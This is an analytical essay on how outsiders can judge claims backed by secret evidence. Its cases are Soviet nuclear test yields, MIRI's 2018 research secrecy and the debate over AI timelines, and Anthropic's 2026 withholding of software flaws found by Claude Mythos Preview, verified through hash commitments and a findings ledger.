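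These calculations did not completely clear the Soviets. Even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest tests at Semipalatinsk averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought that the tests might have been somewhat over the limit, that the correction might need to be larger, or that small errors in the formula might explain the excess. Sykes and his colleagues used a smaller correction of 0.35 but got lower yields. Their six largest tests averaged 153 kilotons from P waves alone, and 150 when they included surface waves. A smaller correction alone would have raised the yields, so the two groups must have differed over something else as well. But both results were close to the limit, and far below the 600 or 700 kilotons that the uncorrected formula gave.

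### The official correction

Defense Department researchers had demonstrated the difference between the sites in the early 1970s, and the department had cleared their studies for publication, but officials did not accept the conclusion. When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests reported yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately to Moscow, which rejected the charge.

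In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. Evernden and Marsh complain that officials never explained why. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Such caution is reasonable if the main worry is missing a violation, but it also makes legal tests look illegal, so the resulting high estimates are poor evidence of cheating. American planners had made a similar mistake during the missile gap, when their cautious assumptions reached the public as predictions.

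More secret evidence reached the public through leaks. *Alarming Soviet Developments*, a 1980 column in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited congressional sources who put a Soviet test of 14 September that year at around 700 kilotons. Satellite photographs reportedly supported this estimate by showing that the Soviets had parked their measurement vans about twice as far away as usual and that the explosion had cracked the ground more than earlier ones. Sykes and his colleagues later estimated the same test at 150 kilotons. The photographs may well have shown that this test was bigger than earlier ones, but that would make it illegal only if the earlier ones had been close to the limit.

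Officials' suspicions about the pattern of Soviet tests had the same weakness. About two years after the limit took effect, the largest magnitudes at the Kazakh site rose from about 5.8 to 6.2, which means the yields roughly tripled. If the Soviets had been testing at the 150-kiloton limit before, they were now far above it. But they may have tested well below the limit there at first, and then moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from their Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya.

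The government raised its correction several times in the decade before 1988, as new evidence came in. Evernden and Marsh wrote in August 1987 that the correction was "only now" moving towards the proper value. The government's accusation nevertheless stayed the same. In March 1987 Reagan repeated, in a message published by the Reagan Library, that the Soviets had "likely violated" the treaty. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, told a House committee that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He gave this as the reason for calling a violation likely ("That is why we say that it is likely"), although being unable to rule out a violation does not make one likely.

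Some critics accused the government of dishonesty. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says that the accusations of Soviet violations "were known to be false when first made". The history of the correction does not establish this, because a cautious panel could have set it too low in good faith. It is harder to excuse officials who kept making the accusations after the estimates behind them had come down.

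### What a factor of two meant

Officials described the accuracy of seismic estimates as a "factor of two", meaning that if the Soviets tested at 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1987 Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators on test limits, told senators that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons "may have, with 95 percent probability", a true yield as high as 300. A listener could easily conclude that the Soviets had a good chance of testing at twice the limit undetected.

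The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or lower. The chance was about 1 in 1,600 that two such tests would both be measured that low, and about 1 in 64,000 that three would. These last two figures are too low, because multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the errors are independent, and a mistake in the correction for the rock would shift every estimate in the same direction. The office said that most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests near the limit came from this kind of shared error. Its better argument was that the Soviets could exploit such a mistake only if the Americans were underestimating Soviet tests and the Soviets knew it. The American protests are unlikely to have given them that impression.

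The office also compared Soviet tests with American ones. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about ten had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. When a country tests close to the limit, some estimates will always exceed it even if the country obeys the treaty, so the office concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance. When administration witnesses told a House committee that the study was flawed, the committee asked for technical evidence and got none.

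### Agreement across the secrecy line

Government and weapons-laboratory scientists, as well as academics, questioned the alleged violations. Evernden worked for the government. Livermore, which needed to test its weapons, had made its own statistical studies of the Soviet tests. In February 1987 Milo Nordyke, the head of its treaty verification programme, testified in public that the Soviets appeared to be observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. His testimony deserves particular weight because Livermore had access to classified information and no obvious interest in clearing the Soviets.

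Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, wrote to a senator the same month that a Defense Intelligence Agency review panel had also concluded that seismic evidence was the most reliable basis for estimating Soviet yields. Outsiders could see much of the seismic evidence but none of the satellite photographs. If the panel was right, the secret evidence was unlikely to overturn a sound reading of the public evidence.

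The government's critics had interests too. Sykes and Evernden had argued in "The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban" (*Scientific American*, 1982) that seismic networks could monitor a complete ban on testing. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that took part in the dispute. But readers did not have to rely on the critics' honesty, because other seismologists could get the recordings and repeat the calculations.

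The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* objected that any finding of a violation depended on interpreting signals received thousands of miles away. This was true, but it weakened accusations of Soviet violations as much as claims of Soviet compliance.

Outside experts checked a similar accusation in 1997, after the CIA reported a Russian nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *CIA Erred in Nuclear Test Allegations*, independent scientists and the British, French and Norwegian governments said the CIA had put the tremor in the wrong place. It was apparently an earthquake about 80 miles offshore, as Russia had claimed.

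### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around the Soviet test site. The Soviets had suspended nuclear testing from August 1985 to February 1987, so the stations had no tests to record at first. But the Soviets set off chemical explosions of known size nearby. A station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded one of only 10 tons, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

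That explosion was 15,000 times smaller than the treaty limit, so it could not settle how large the biggest Soviet tests had been. But the stations could measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, and their presence showed that Moscow would allow American instruments near its test site, which experts in the 1970s had thought unlikely.

In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 more stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, while Barker complained that seismologists had "no hard data" for their estimates of Soviet yields. Van der Vink and Paine think the administration avoided collecting such data because it would have strengthened the case for a complete test ban. They quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that some people in government wanted to slow progress towards a ban by spending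 time on methods that could not monitor one.

Gaffney meant CORRTEX, which the administration preferred to seismology. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. Officials said this was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could do as well once someone had calibrated the Soviet site with explosions of known yield. CORRTEX could measure only tests that the host country had announced, so it could not detect secret ones.

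The two governments tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, with one explosion at each country's test site. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured the American explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. The news agency TASS said that Soviet seismologists had measured it at 140, as planned. TASS had an obvious interest in this result, and one explosion cannot show which method is better. CORRTEX may have performed within its stated margin of error. Despite the CORRTEX reading, the State Department declared that the test had complied with the treaty, and an American ambassador said that it was clearly below the limit. They were right that a reading slightly above 150 did not prove a violation, and the same reasoning applied to Soviet tests.

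In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The treaty came into force that December, with new provisions for checking compliance.

### Yields that stayed secret

Outsiders could not tell whether a particular Soviet test was 145 kilotons or 165. They could show that the pattern of tests looked like compliance and that claims of several hundred kilotons were very probably wrong, but they could not rule out a few small breaches. The two governments had agreed to overlook some breaches of that kind. Outsiders also had no access to the official constants or the rest of the classified case. Seismic waves reveal little about a test's purpose and even less about the weapon's design, which inspectors would have to protect if they ever had to confirm that an object was a warhead.

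The American government had the yields of six Soviet explosions, which outside seismologists could have used to calibrate the Soviet site directly, but it refused to release them. The Soviets had supplied five of the yields, from past tests, and the sixth came from the joint experiment. An NRDC scientist testified that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him Moscow was willing to publish the data from the joint experiment. The former American ambassador to the testing talks said the two sides had never agreed to release the data. The NRDC and a lawyers' group sued for the yields, but a court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union broke up.

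In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier tests. Seismologists had Norwegian recordings of four of the more recent ones, and the magnitudes fitted the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. The sample was small and the Soviets had reported the yields themselves, but the agreement supported the seismologists' claim that they could measure Soviet tests from abroad.

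## Secret reasons for expecting advanced AI soon, 2018–2020

In the late 2010s, some people who worked on the risks of AI believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, might be only a decade or two away. Many of them also advised against sharing their reasons, partly because a good explanation might help somebody build AGI. Nobody could check a private opinion about when advanced AI would arrive in the way that anyone who doubted the official figures for Soviet nuclear tests could get the seismic recordings and redo the calculation.

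### MIRI stops publishing by default

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked mainly on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. That November its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described this as a first in a field where researchers routinely post their papers online. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because other researchers would learn from its consequences.

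Soares's main worry was that research meant to make AI safe might also make it more powerful. He did not know whether MIRI's ideas would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and he thought it might take years to find out. Interval arithmetic controls errors by calculating an upper and a lower bound for each result, but it does not make computers faster, so publishing something like it would be harmless. Probability theory cannot itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how researchers discovered the methods that can.

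Soares had other reasons for keeping the research private. Researchers were shying away from ideas whose consequences worried them, and they reported thinking more freely in private. Writing for outsiders took time, and the ideas were still half-formed. Soares compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had turned them into equations. These reasons would apply equally to a team working on something harmless.

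Soares wrote that there was "significant uncertainty and disagreement about timelines inside MIRI", and he did not justify the policy by saying that AGI was close. His argument for secrecy was weaker if timelines were short. If existing methods were about to produce AGI, MIRI's theories would hardly have time to influence how anyone built it. Publishing was most dangerous if other researchers had many years to develop the ideas.

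### What donors and recruits had to trust

Outsiders learned the general themes of the new research. MIRI wanted a new foundation for optimisation, the process by which an AI system searches for a good solution, as an alternative to the trial-and-error adjustment that trains today's systems. It wanted parts of the system's thinking to be transparent, and it wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell. Soares said that he and his colleagues knew of many foolish ways to attempt such work and believed their own ways "have a shot", but readers could not tell the foolish ways from MIRI's.

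He expected substantial drawbacks. Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support, recruits would have fewer chances to try working with MIRI before joining, and researchers elsewhere would be less able to give useful criticism. He also said he was describing how he thought about the decision, not offering an argument that should persuade any rational person.

Four days later MIRI opened its annual fundraiser, which raised $946,981 from 345 donors (MIRI 2018). The total passed the first target of $500,000 but fell short of the second, $1.2 million. Donors had some public evidence in MIRI's earlier published work, such as logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. But a good record in one line of research is only moderate evidence about a different line that outsiders can't see.

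Recruits were in a better position, since they could talk to the staff, attend workshops and eventually see the research by taking the job. Taking it meant moving to Berkeley. Soares said that he, two colleagues and a number of AI safety researchers saw the work as having "a significant chance of boosting humanity's survival odds". MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff since the previous year's fundraiser and expected six to eight hires by the end of 2019.

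Sympathetic outsiders disagreed about the policy. Several commented on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk discuss it. One thought the policy made sense for research progress but was very bad for building a field. Another recognised the problem from biosecurity, where experts avoid describing the attacks they are trying to prevent. A doctoral student working on related questions worried about spending years on ideas that MIRI already had. MIRI could not easily prevent this, because telling him which ideas to avoid would reveal them.

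### Rumours about timelines

Outsiders had trouble distinguishing secrecy about research results from secrecy about timelines. In 2019 a LessWrong user, Riceissa, asked about a rumour that the leaders of MIRI and a sister organisation privately thought AGI was very near and disaster likely. People replied by citing public statements. In one, MIRI had said that its staff collectively still assigned a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by 2035, although they thought an earlier date more likely than they had a year or two before. In another, from March 2016, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky said that he seemed to be planning for between 8 and 40 years, and that nobody had good knowledge of the date.

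Riceissa had already seen these statements and had asked because they did not sound like what people were saying in private. The discrepancy may have meant little, since "perhaps within ten years" can easily become "within ten years" as a rumour spreads, but nobody could tell whether it mattered without knowing the reasons.

The longest reply described an information cascade, in which each person adopts a belief because others seem to hold it, and few check the evidence. The writer thought that many people expected AGI soon because their leaders looked frightened. When followers asked those leaders why, "clued-in people" at several organisations recommended not sharing information about timelines. The writer accepted that some secrets are important, but found it worrying that people would spread an alarm while withholding what others needed to judge it.

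Followers also guessed where the belief had come from. One rumour was that Dario Amodei, who did not yet run Anthropic, had talked a great deal about short timelines at a conference and frightened everyone, including MIRI. Another participant called the idea that MIRI deferred to him on timelines "not even remotely reasonable". If the rumour had been true, several opinions that seemed independent would all have come from Amodei. Outsiders need to know whether opinions are independent before counting how many people agree, and secrecy about reasons makes this hard to find out.

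### Taylor's accusation

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published a LessWrong post called "The AI Timelines Scam". She began with an AI organisation, which she did not name, that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. The organisation also said that many of its reasons for thinking so were secret, because anyone who learned them could build AGI sooner.

Together these claims make an appeal to undisclosed evidence that is very hard to challenge. Outsiders cannot check the forecast for two decades or examine the reasons for it, and asking to see those reasons looks irresponsible. Taylor thought the most likely explanation was that the story was false. She considered it possible but unlikely that some researchers really had private information showing that AGI was near.

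Taylor's post should not be read as a description of MIRI's announcement, because Soares had not said that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years or that MIRI had secret evidence of it. Perhaps somebody at MIRI or elsewhere had said so in private, but readers could not check that either. Taylor's accusation thus had some of the weakness she was complaining about, since she did not name the organisation, which left it unable to answer and others unable to compare the accusation with what it had said.

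Her argument from incentives was easier to assess. A project attracts more money if it promises results soon than if it promises them in fifty years, so people raising money for AI are under pressure to shorten their forecasts. She cited the Human Brain Project, whose founder had said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years, and which won a very large European grant. She also mentioned a survey in which 73 per cent of technology executives expected AGI within a decade. She did not think that most of these people were consciously lying, and motivated reasoning could produce the same forecasts and attract the same money.

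### An AI gap

Taylor compared this to the missile gap, which she presented as a lie by the Air Force to justify building more nuclear weapons. The comparison is good, but her account is too simple. The Air Force did stand to gain from its high estimates, but the CIA and the rival services also forecast far too many Soviet missiles, even though they did not stand to gain.

Taylor and the writer on information cascades feared something closer to what happened inside RAND, where Ellsberg and his colleagues sincerely took the missile gap for granted even though they had security clearances. A community that privately expected AGI within a decade could have made the same kind of mistake without anyone lying.

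The comparison fails in one important respect. Satellite photographs could show whether Soviet missiles were on their launchers in 1961, but a claim about AI timelines concerns inventions that nobody has made yet. Even complete access to an organisation's files would therefore leave a good deal of guesswork. This should make outsiders more doubtful of a confident forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon, but it doesn't support a confident forecast that it is far off.

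### Bias in both directions

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected to the word "scam". He pointed out that Taylor was using it for people who honestly report conclusions they have reached through unconscious bias. He argued that if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was probably biased, like everybody else, she would reasonably be offended. Taylor replied that she did not know how conscious the swindler Bernard Madoff had been of lying, but that he had run a pyramid scheme regardless.

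Taylor's reply works for Madoff because investigators could examine his accounts and show that the money was missing. Nobody had done anything comparable for AI forecasts. The dispute was about whether those forecasts were wrong, so she needed evidence that they were before the comparison could support her case. She acknowledged in the post that she would have written it differently, or not at all, if she had found merit in "the technical arguments that AGI is likely to come soon". Her case therefore rested partly on a technical judgement that the post did not set out.

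Alexander's stronger objection was that Taylor had examined motives on only one side. Someone who called the Democratic Party a scam could list real pressures that lead Americans to support it, such as family loyalty and campaign advertising, but the list would show nothing until the writer had looked for similar pressures on Republicans and tried to estimate which were greater. He thought Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines.

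Another commenter supplied some of the material for that essay, writing that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype. Older researchers remembered the "AI winters", when inflated promises had led to disappointment and lost funding, and saying that AGI was far away sounded scientific. The commenter listed four prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who had said so in public. Taylor accepted that there was some pressure towards mainstream opinion but denied that she could have made an equally good case for the other side.

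Alexander also noted that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, so companies' inflated promises had little to do with them. He was too generous. As one person replied, nonprofits and universities sell advice, and "This new thing has great opportunities and great risks" is an excellent advertisement for it. MIRI's donors were more likely to give if they thought the matter urgent. Still, Alexander was right about the main point. Outsiders can treat a list of motives as a reason to ask for better evidence, but they cannot infer from it in which direction, or how far, the forecasts are wrong.

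### Why a worried insider stays quiet

A commenter called Vaniver made what is probably the best argument against treating silence as a sign of fraud. Suppose Alice fears that terrorists will turn to biological weapons, and avoids the subject in public so she doesn't give them ideas. A sceptic then writes that such weapons are very hard to use and that countermeasures waste money. If Alice knows he is wrong, she could refute him by listing the steps for using them, but that would mean publishing instructions for mass murder, which is far worse than leaving the public with a mistaken opinion. So she says nothing, and the sceptic appears to be right.

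Public argument about a hazard can therefore become one-sided, because only people who doubt the danger are free to explain their reasons. The absence of a rebuttal is thus weak evidence that the sceptics are right. But Alice would be just as silent if she had no rebuttal, as would someone who had only heard that she was worried, so her silence doesn't show whether the warning is true.

Another participant thought that people could publish their probabilities for AGI by various dates, say what share of their reasoning they were withholding, and explain the rest, such as the historical base rates they had used. He argued that keeping everything private did serious harm, since safety researchers who never exposed their reasoning to criticism were more likely to be wrong and to work on the wrong problems. He also noted that publishing a secret argument can do less harm the less reliable it is,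 because a mistaken theory of how to build AGI will not help anybody build it.

That last point has limits, because an argument may be right about a technique and wrong about the date. Even a conclusion stated without its reasons can reveal information. One commenter recalled that the American government had justified the Space Shuttle with savings that did not add up. By this account, Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were rational, inferred that the Shuttle had a secret use, and built a copy to be ready for it. If there had been a secret use, they might have worked out what it was. But as far as the commenter knew there was none, so the story is also a warning to outsiders who assume that a puzzling claim must have good hidden reasons behind it.

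### What the physicists withheld in 1939 and 1940

One commenter defended secrecy about timelines by arguing that scientists with private information about whether nuclear weapons were possible had been sensible to keep quiet, since discussing it openly would have had drawbacks. Similarly, the commenter argued, if someone expects AGI soon because two technologies might fit together, saying so would encourage somebody to combine them.

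The physicists did keep secrets, but narrower ones than this suggests. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams at Columbia University, found that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons might split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. Szilard wanted to keep the results from Germany. Fermi reluctantly agreed, and the Columbia physicists asked the journal to hold their papers. The attempt soon failed because Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had found the same thing and published it. German physicists read the French results and within weeks were alerting their government to the possibility of a bomb.

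Szilard's second attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940 he persuaded Fermi's team not to publish its measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, a figure the Germans got wrong. This is one of the best historical examples of a justified secret, because the team withheld a specific number with an obvious use that few other people could have measured.

Newspapers and scientific journals discussed the possibility of a bomb in 1939. Szilard helped write the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed that August. It said that such bombs were conceivable and named the researchers whose work pointed to them. The physicists hid a measurement from the public, but they gave their conclusion to someone who could act on it and let competent colleagues check the evidence.

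The precedent supports withholding the equivalent of the carbon figure, such as a method that would make AI systems much more capable. It gives much less support to concealing a probability, or to asking the public to accept a forecast without being told who has checked it. Soares's policy falls between these cases. He claimed only that he could not tell in advance which results would prove dangerous, not that he knew of a dangerous one. That is an honest reason for caution, but it could justify withholding nearly any result.

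The fission case also shows that silence can be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. He was right, whereas the officials who copied the Shuttle reasoned in much the same way and were wrong.

### Who could vouch for the secret

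Taylor suggested that people whose reasons were too dangerous to publish could show them to an arbiter whom both sides trusted, and the arbiter could report whether the reasons were any good. The American Physical Society's panel had done something similar for directed-energy weapons in the 1980s, and people who would never see the classified briefings took its verdict seriously.

Vaniver asked whether anybody in this field was generally trusted. Many of the people he considered trustworthy had earned that reputation through private information, even if only that somebody had talked to "Carol" and found her sensible. An outsider who relied on Carol would therefore also have to rely on whoever vouched for her. Taylor conceded that no arbiter was trusted by everyone, but thought that two people who disagreed could usually find a third whom both trusted.

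She was probably right about two people who know each other. Her solution works less well for a large public, because each reader would need a different intermediary, and in a small field most of the candidates have worked with the claimant or raised money from the same donors. The physicists' panel named its members, listed their employers, and printed enough numbers for opponents to attack, so it did not depend on everyone knowing the members personally.

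### The research programme's failure

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on its undisclosed research but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later MIRI (2020) announced that the main project had "largely failed". Soares explained that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments.

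Outsiders were no better able to check this statement than the optimistic one of 2018, but it is more credible, because an organisation that depends on donations has little to gain by inventing a failure. The statement also counts in favour of Soares's honesty. The outcome shows that his private view of the research, which he had asked donors and recruits to take seriously, was too hopeful, but not that he had misled anyone, since he had called the work "blue sky" research from the start.

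Secrecy made the failure less useful. Publishing a failed experiment lets other researchers avoid the same approach, but after MIRI's announcement, a researcher with a similar idea could not tell whether it was the one that had failed. Soares thought a mistake in the method might have caused the failure, but nobody outside MIRI could point one out.

Donors kept funding MIRI. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and about $2 million from others, and it spent slightly more than $7.4 million. In a later discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, somebody replying for the institute said that it published no exhaustive list of outputs and spending because it wanted the freedom to try strange things without justifying each one, not because its research was closed. The person added that MIRI sought only donors who accepted this. By then it had turned towards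 policy and public outreach, a change that a reader of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* called "rational, timely, humble".

The project that failed was an attempt to find a safer way of building AI, so its failure is almost no evidence about how soon other people would build AGI by other means. Soares even gave the short time available as one of his reasons for stopping, since the work was going too slowly to be finished before AGI might arrive. A critic who took "largely failed" as proof that the short timelines had been a scam would be confusing the undisclosed research with the undisclosed reasons for expecting AGI soon.

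People now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did in 2019. Amodei, for example, has estimated perhaps one or two years. One participant in the argument over Taylor's post had predicted that enthusiasm for deep learning would crash. Six years later, that person admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects, and thought the enthusiasts of 2019 had been right that AI was badly underrated, though perhaps wrong to call what was coming AGI.

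This supports the people who expected rapid progress, but it does not show that their secret reasons were sound. Anyone could have reached the same view from public results such as those of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Yudkowsky had argued from them openly. Taylor's 20-year period also does not end until 2039. Shane Legg's forecast requires much less trust. In 2011 Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, publicly gave AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018 and a 50 per cent chance by 2028.

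## Claude Mythos Preview and its undisclosed software vulnerabilities, 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text, but published only a much smaller version. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, which let anyone test it. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It had presented the delay as a precaution and an experiment, not as a forecast of disaster, though sceptics of AI companies' warnings still cite GPT-2 as a model that was supposedly too dangerous to release and turned out to be harmless.

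Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, made a much stronger claim on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

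### What Anthropic claimed and withheld

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, claimed that the model could find vulnerabilities and build exploits with little or no human help. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, although the test left out some of the browser's normal defences.

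In April, maintainers had yet to patch over 99 per cent of the software flaws that Anthropic said it had found, so the company would not describe them. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". The reason for secrecy was good but temporary, since a software flaw loses most of its danger once users have installed the patch, whereas nobody can say when a weapon design will be safe to publish.

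Outsiders could examine a few of the flaws immediately by comparing the code before and after the patch. The best known were a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security; a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system; and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. These examples showed that the model had found real flaws that experts had missed for years, but not how many more there were. They also varied in severity, and Carlini and colleagues said that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

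The claim of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Claude had rated the severity of each flaw, and human contractors had checked 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89 per cent of cases and came within one level of it in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the rest were similar, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity, but that they could not be certain of this.

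flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, complained that the 244-page technical document published with the model gave no count of undiscovered flaws and no false-positive rate, meaning the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real. It matters little which document a number appears in. The missing rate was a more serious gap, since a program that reports thousands of flaws is not much use if most of them are imaginary.

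### How a hash commitment works

Carlini and colleagues published 15 hash commitments so that people could later check some of the hidden claims. Each commitment is a short fingerprint of a secret document, which people can compare with the document when it comes out.

Suppose a locksmith discovers that a bank's back door does not lock. She wants to be able to prove that she knew this in April, but she does not want to tell burglars.

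1. She writes down her secret: BACK DOOR.
2. She turns it into a number by a rule that everyone knows. A counts as 1, B as 2 and so on. She multiplies each letter's value by its place in the message and adds up the results: 2×1 + 1×2 + 3×3 + 11×4 + 4×5 + 15×6 + 15×7 + 18×8 = 416.
3. She prints the number 416 in a newspaper on 7 April.
4. The bank mends the lock, and she publishes the message.
5. Anyone can now repeat the sum and get 416. If she had really written SIDE DOOR in April, the newspaper would have printed 428.

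This rule is too simple for real use. A cheat could soon find a different message that also adds up to 416, and a burglar could calculate the number for every door in the building until one matched. Anthropic used a standard public formula called SHA-3, which turns a document of any length into a string of 56 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same string, or to work out a long, unseen document from its string.

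So when Anthropic opens a commitment, the public can be confident that the document existed, word for word, by the date other people first saw the hash. The newspaper matters because if the locksmith had only written 416 in her diary, readers would have to trust her about the date.

The hash does not show that the document is true. Carlini and colleagues noted that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". The locksmith could have been wrong about the door or missed an open window. She could also have published a hundred numbers and later revealed only the messages that turned out to be correct. Even a correct message would not prove that she had found the fault herself, just as a report on a real flaw does not establish that a model found it without human help.

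### The promises made in April

Anthropic promised to replace each of the 15 hashes with a link to the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, the deadline was 20 August 2026. A copy of the post from 17 July still showed all 15 hashes, with none visibly replaced by a link. Anthropic was not necessarily late by then, but it had less reason to wait before releasing its report on a critical flaw in a cryptography library, because that flaw had become public on the morning of the post.

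It is unconfirmed whether the company revealed the material behind the April hashes after July. It has since published thousands more hashes in an online ledger, but these use a longer version of the formula, so readers cannot match them to the April hashes by comparing the strings.

In April, human contractors were checking every report before Anthropic sent it out. Carlini and colleagues expected that the company might eventually have to relax this rule, and also promised to announce any change in advance. By November, Anthropic had sent thousands of reports without outside review. The ledger discloses this, but does not show whether the company announced the change beforehand.

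### What the ledger of November 2026 establishes

The ledger is the best public evidence about the flaws. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November, covering findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | A Claude model reported a possible flaw |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | A security firm tried to reproduce the flaw |
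| Judged valid | 6,009 | The firm decided it was real, though not necessarily new or worth fixing |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic sent a report, with outside review in 1,862 cases and without it in 3,225 |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainer released a fix |

The reviewers were six security firms that Anthropic had hired, so outsiders should treat them somewhat like a company's auditors, who know more than the public but depend on the company for their fee. The firms had a reason to be careful, because their reports would go to maintainers, who would notice if the flaws did not exist. They rejected 367 findings, or about 6 per cent.

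That low rejection rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic prioritised findings that looked serious and the firms did not see a random sample. "Valid" is also defined broadly enough to include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could rarely reach the code.

Of the 302 flaws in the ledger that Claude rated critical, the firms called only 170 critical. They nearly always agreed when Claude rated a flaw high, and most of its ratings were high, so across all severity levels they matched its rating exactly in 88 per cent of cases and came within one level in 97.9 per cent. The April estimate of more than a thousand critical flaws therefore deserved more doubt than a reader would have inferred from an overall agreement rate of 89 per cent.

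The comparison also covers only 1,868 flaws, fewer than a third of those the firms had reviewed. It leaves out findings not on the ledger, which lists flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Since the company reports serious flaws first, the ledger was probably less likely to include findings that the firms had downgraded. An earlier count, in which the model was much better at finding real flaws than at judging their severity, supports this suspicion. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, the outside firms or Anthropic had reviewed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical by 22 May. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094, or 62 per cent, as high or critical.

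Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without outside review. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false positives. The unreviewed reports show that Anthropic thought the flaws worth reporting, but they don't independently confirm them. The 3,635 acknowledgements add little evidence, because a maintainer can acknowledge a report without agreeing that the flaw is real.

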